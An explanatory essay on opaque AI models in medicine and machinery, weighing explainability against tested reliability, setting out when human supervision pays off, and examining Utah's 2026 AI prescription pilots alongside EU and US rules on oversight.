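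Readable models also don't make people good at spotting errors, as the experiment with the overpriced apartment showed. Rudin's milder proposal, which avoids both problems, is that anyone who offers an opaque model for a serious decision should have to report how well a readable one does at the same task. If the readable model does as well, they would have to justify offering the opaque one.

### Trust what has passed a trial

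The philosopher Alex John London defends nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it reduces pain, and researchers still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London concludes that putting explanations ahead of accuracy could harm patients, and that regulators should test each system for a defined task and restrict it to that task.

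Good explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave flecainide or a similar drug to heart attack survivors. The reasoning seemed sound, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

A model can pass an accuracy test and still be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. A readable model trained on the same records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction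 to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and they could not easily check.

London's position still holds in this example if the test measures patient outcomes. A randomized trial of the pneumonia model would have counted deaths with and without its advice, much as the Swedish mammography trial counted cancers. However, such a trial would have revealed the fault through patients' deaths, while researchers found it by reading the rule, without putting anyone at risk. An explanation seems most valuable before a trial, when people are deciding what is safe enough to try.

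Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that developers keep updating their models, so the version in use may not be one that anybody has tested. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials.

### Reliable at what?

Durán and Jongsma give a philosophical basis for the view that testing is enough in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). *Reliabilism* is the philosophical position that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis. *Computational reliabilism* applies this to computers. Evidence that a system is reliable can come from checks on the software, tests of how stable its results are, its record of success and failure, and expert judgment.

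Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a doctor should do whatever a reliable model suggests. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of surviving an operation. The doctor has good reason to believe the figure, but whether to operate depends on what the patient wants.

A harder problem is that reliability is always measured over some group of cases, and people have to choose the group. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 95% right overall, but only half right among the 500 scans from patients with an unusual implant.

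| Group | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the implant | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,250 | 97.4% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

A doctor who sees only the bottom row will badly overestimate how reliable the model's answer is for a patient with an implant. Somebody could have calculated the top row, but only after suspecting that implants matter. An explanation of how the model processes scans might raise that suspicion. Without one, people have to guess which groups to test. The reliabilist claim that a good record can justify trust seems right, but it is harder to know which cases the record covers when the model cannot be explained.

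### Are people any easier to explain?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Judges and doctors give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons often leave out what influenced them, and people can be sincerely wrong about their own motives. A judge can explain a ruling in a few sentences about the facts and the law, without describing the brain activity behind it, and the paper argues that the same sort of explanation should be enough from a machine.

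In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI systems, but replies that their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden parts of people's thinking are similar. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. People can therefore infer a lot about a stranger from their long experience with others, but may learn little about one model from experience with another.

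A driving test usually takes less than an hour, and no examiner checks whether the applicant can recognize a person pushing a bicycle across a road. Examiners can safely assume this ability because practically everyone who can see well enough to pass the rest of the test has it. That assumption did not hold for Uber's test car, which could drive through Tempe but failed to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle across a road there.

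Shared motives also support the assumption. Most drivers want to get home alive and would be horrified to hurt someone, so they slow down for dangers that no instructor mentioned. Gradient descent, by contrast, gives a network whatever tendencies lowered its error in training. People are also personally accountable. A doctor knows that careless prescribing can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a license. A court can make an AI company pay damages, but the model has no license or money to lose.

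Hill's description of human opacity as "safe" is too generous, since people drive drunk, and they discriminate without noticing it. Hill's leading example, an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal, is also very different from a model that reads mammograms. The argument works without that description or example. It justifies asking more of AI than of people now, but not necessarily forever. Hill allows that the difference might disappear for an opaque AI of a single kind that changed slowly and that people had long observed.

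### From "cannot be explained" to "must be supervised"

A system doesn't need human supervision just because nobody can explain it, though people often assume it does. Nobody can fully explain why a music service picked a particular song, but the choice doesn't need a person's approval. A metal press, by contrast, needs guards and a trained operator even though engineers can explain every part of it.

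When people cannot fully explain how a system produces its outputs, they have to predict its behavior from its record, which covers only conditions like those it has already operated in. Its behavior in new conditions is therefore uncertain. Whether that uncertainty justifies supervision depends on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and who would suffer.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on severity. Checking a decision in advance is worth the cost if

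p × c × H > S

- p is the chance that the decision is wrong.
- c is the chance that the supervisor catches the error.
- H is the harm the error would do.
- S is the cost of the check.

An opaque model with the same record can be worth checking in one use and not in another. Suppose it has made 300 decisions without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, and a cautious person would use that figure. Suppose also that a supervisor catches half of all errors and each check costs $10. If a wrong skin cream does $200 worth of harm, a check prevents at most 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 = $1 of harm on average, so it isn't worth $10. If a wrong dose of a heart drug does $1 million worth of harm, a check could prevent $5,000 of harm on average.

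If a mistake could cause irreversible harm, the check has to happen before anyone acts on the system's output. If a cream irritates someone's skin, a doctor who reviews the prescription a week later can still stop it, and most of the harm will heal. But if an injection kills the patient, a review a week later can only protect future patients.

The formula also adds up harm without regard to who bears it. A Waymo passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while a road worker behind a line of cones did not choose the car or the risk and can't opt out. This is a reason to give the worker more protection than we would based on total harm alone, and to let a public authority set the conditions on the worker's behalf.

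Another premise, rarely stated, is that supervision works. If c is close to zero, the left side is too, however terrible the error. Nobody can react in time to a fast robot arm, for example. In that case the other premises support a speed limit, a fence or not using the robot, but they don't support putting a person beside it with a stop button.

The same premises indicate when supervision could be relaxed. Review after the fact can replace advance approval if errors are reversible, or if fixed limits keep the worst possible error small. Checking a sample can replace checking everything once the same version has a long record in the same conditions, provided somebody would have noticed its failures. Approval is also pointless if supervisors catch almost none of the errors planted to test them, though the system then needs some other protection. None of this requires an explanation of the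 model, but a good one could shorten the record needed by showing which conditions to test. An update to the model, a new group of users or a serious error is a reason to return to closer supervision.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of this kind of staged supervision. Its app asks adults in Utah about their health, scans their face from five angles and can prescribe acne cream without a visit to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe three stages of review, and *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's figures for the number of patients. The last column shows how high the true error rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if physicians had found no errors by the end of each stage.

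| Stage | Who reviews | Possible error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% | 0.2%, on the assumptions below |

(ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

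The figures assume one prescription per patient and physicians who notice every error. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can last about nine months. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in that time, physicians will review 900 of the 9,000. Adding the first 500 gives 1,400 reviewed prescriptions, and 3 ÷ 1,400 is about 0.2%.

Physicians can learn much less from a single month's sample. If 0.6% of prescriptions are wrong, 1,000 prescriptions contain about six errors. Each has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that physicians see none of the six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. They also review every case with a reported side effect, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report anything.

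The clean record in the table is stricter than what the state requires. To advance, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the first condition, but the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The second condition is unlikely to reveal rare harm. If one patient in 10,000 suffers a serious reaction, there is only a 5% chance of seeing one among the first 500 patients. The agreement rate may also overstate the app's accuracy, because the physicians judge prescriptions the AI has already written, and doctors often accept wrong suggestions.

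In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with its renewal decisions in 91% of cases, or 97% after a second physician's review. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% threshold only with the second review included.

The problem of choosing the right group also arose in Doctronic's pilot. The system covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and the agreement originally let it leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending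 the pilot. The pilot continued, but the state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance. If those 250 contained no errors, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be about 1.2%. The state has also removed two drugs, including flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

These records would be far too short for a heart drug, but they are easier to defend for acne cream. Nolla's app can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. Most mistakes will be minor and reversible, the patients have consented, and no one else is put at risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy follows similar reasoning when it chooses what to test, becoming less willing as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. The app's limits aren't perfect. For example, it may depend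 on a patient knowing that she is pregnant and saying so.

The system can also return to an earlier stage. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses automatic prescriptions and again requires a physician to approve every prescription.

Utah makes a person accountable for every prescription by attaching a licensed physician's name to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, so patients have someone to sue. But in the third stage, a physician may be accountable for prescriptions that no physician has read, which can make up as much as 90% of the total. This accountability gives the physician a good reason to insist on tight limits, but it doesn't replace the attention of a doctor who has examined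 the patient.

### What the law requires, and from when

European and US law deal with opacity in different ways, and several of the main EU rules have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; August 2, 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
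| EU Machinery Regulation | An outside body must assess certain safety functions that use machine learning | January 2027 |
| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 520(o) | Some software that advises doctors escapes device rules if they can review the basis of its advice | December 2016 |

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them.

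Experiments give reason to doubt that people can do all of this. Doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI critically still followed errors planted in its output, so awareness isn't enough. A humanoid robot may have no safe state it can reach quickly. The article is most useful if regulators treat it as requiring evidence, so that a company has to measure how many errors its supervisors catch.

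Article 86 gives someone harmed by a decision that relied on a high-risk system the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision from the organization responsible. The right applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules apply. The article doesn't require a complete explanation, so Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't prevent compliance. They themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. But the article sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A lender could send an applicant a clear and sincere list of main reasons even though another standard method might have produced a different list.

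The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is closer to the engineering approach. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that manufacturers can't certify themselves, two of which cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define this phrase in technical terms. The phrase plainly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights stay fixed after training, which can be just as opaque.

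Whether a machine falls into either of the two categories depends on which component keeps people safe. If an opaque model moves a robot arm while an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm when people come near, the scanner performs the safety function, so the arm's model doesn't bring the machine into either category. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of their safety systems. The regulation also says that self-evolving control systems must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which is in effect a legal requirement for a safety envelope. For some software-based safety systems, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the "decision-making process". They can record every activation, but an investigator may learn little from the recording.

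Nolla's pilot raises questions of federal law that Utah can't settle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device that needed review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes similar concerns about the renewal program, because federal misbranding law requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. A prescription that carries a physician's name but that the physician hasn't read may not meet that requirement.

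Federal medical device law does not generally require a complete explanation of a model's outputs. The FDA looks at evidence that a device is safe and effective, or that it is equivalent to one already on the market. Since December 2022 the agency has also been able to approve a developer's plan for future changes, which the developer can then make without a new application. This partly answers the objection that models, unlike drugs, change after their trials.

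The exemption in section 520(o) is different because it depends on explanations. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for health professionals is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images and covers only advice to professionals, so Nolla's app would probably not qualify. A language model that advises doctors might qualify, since it can write a plausible basis for almost any recommendation. A doctor can compare that text with the patient's records and published research, but the text may leave out what changed the model's answer, and the doctor has no way to review that.
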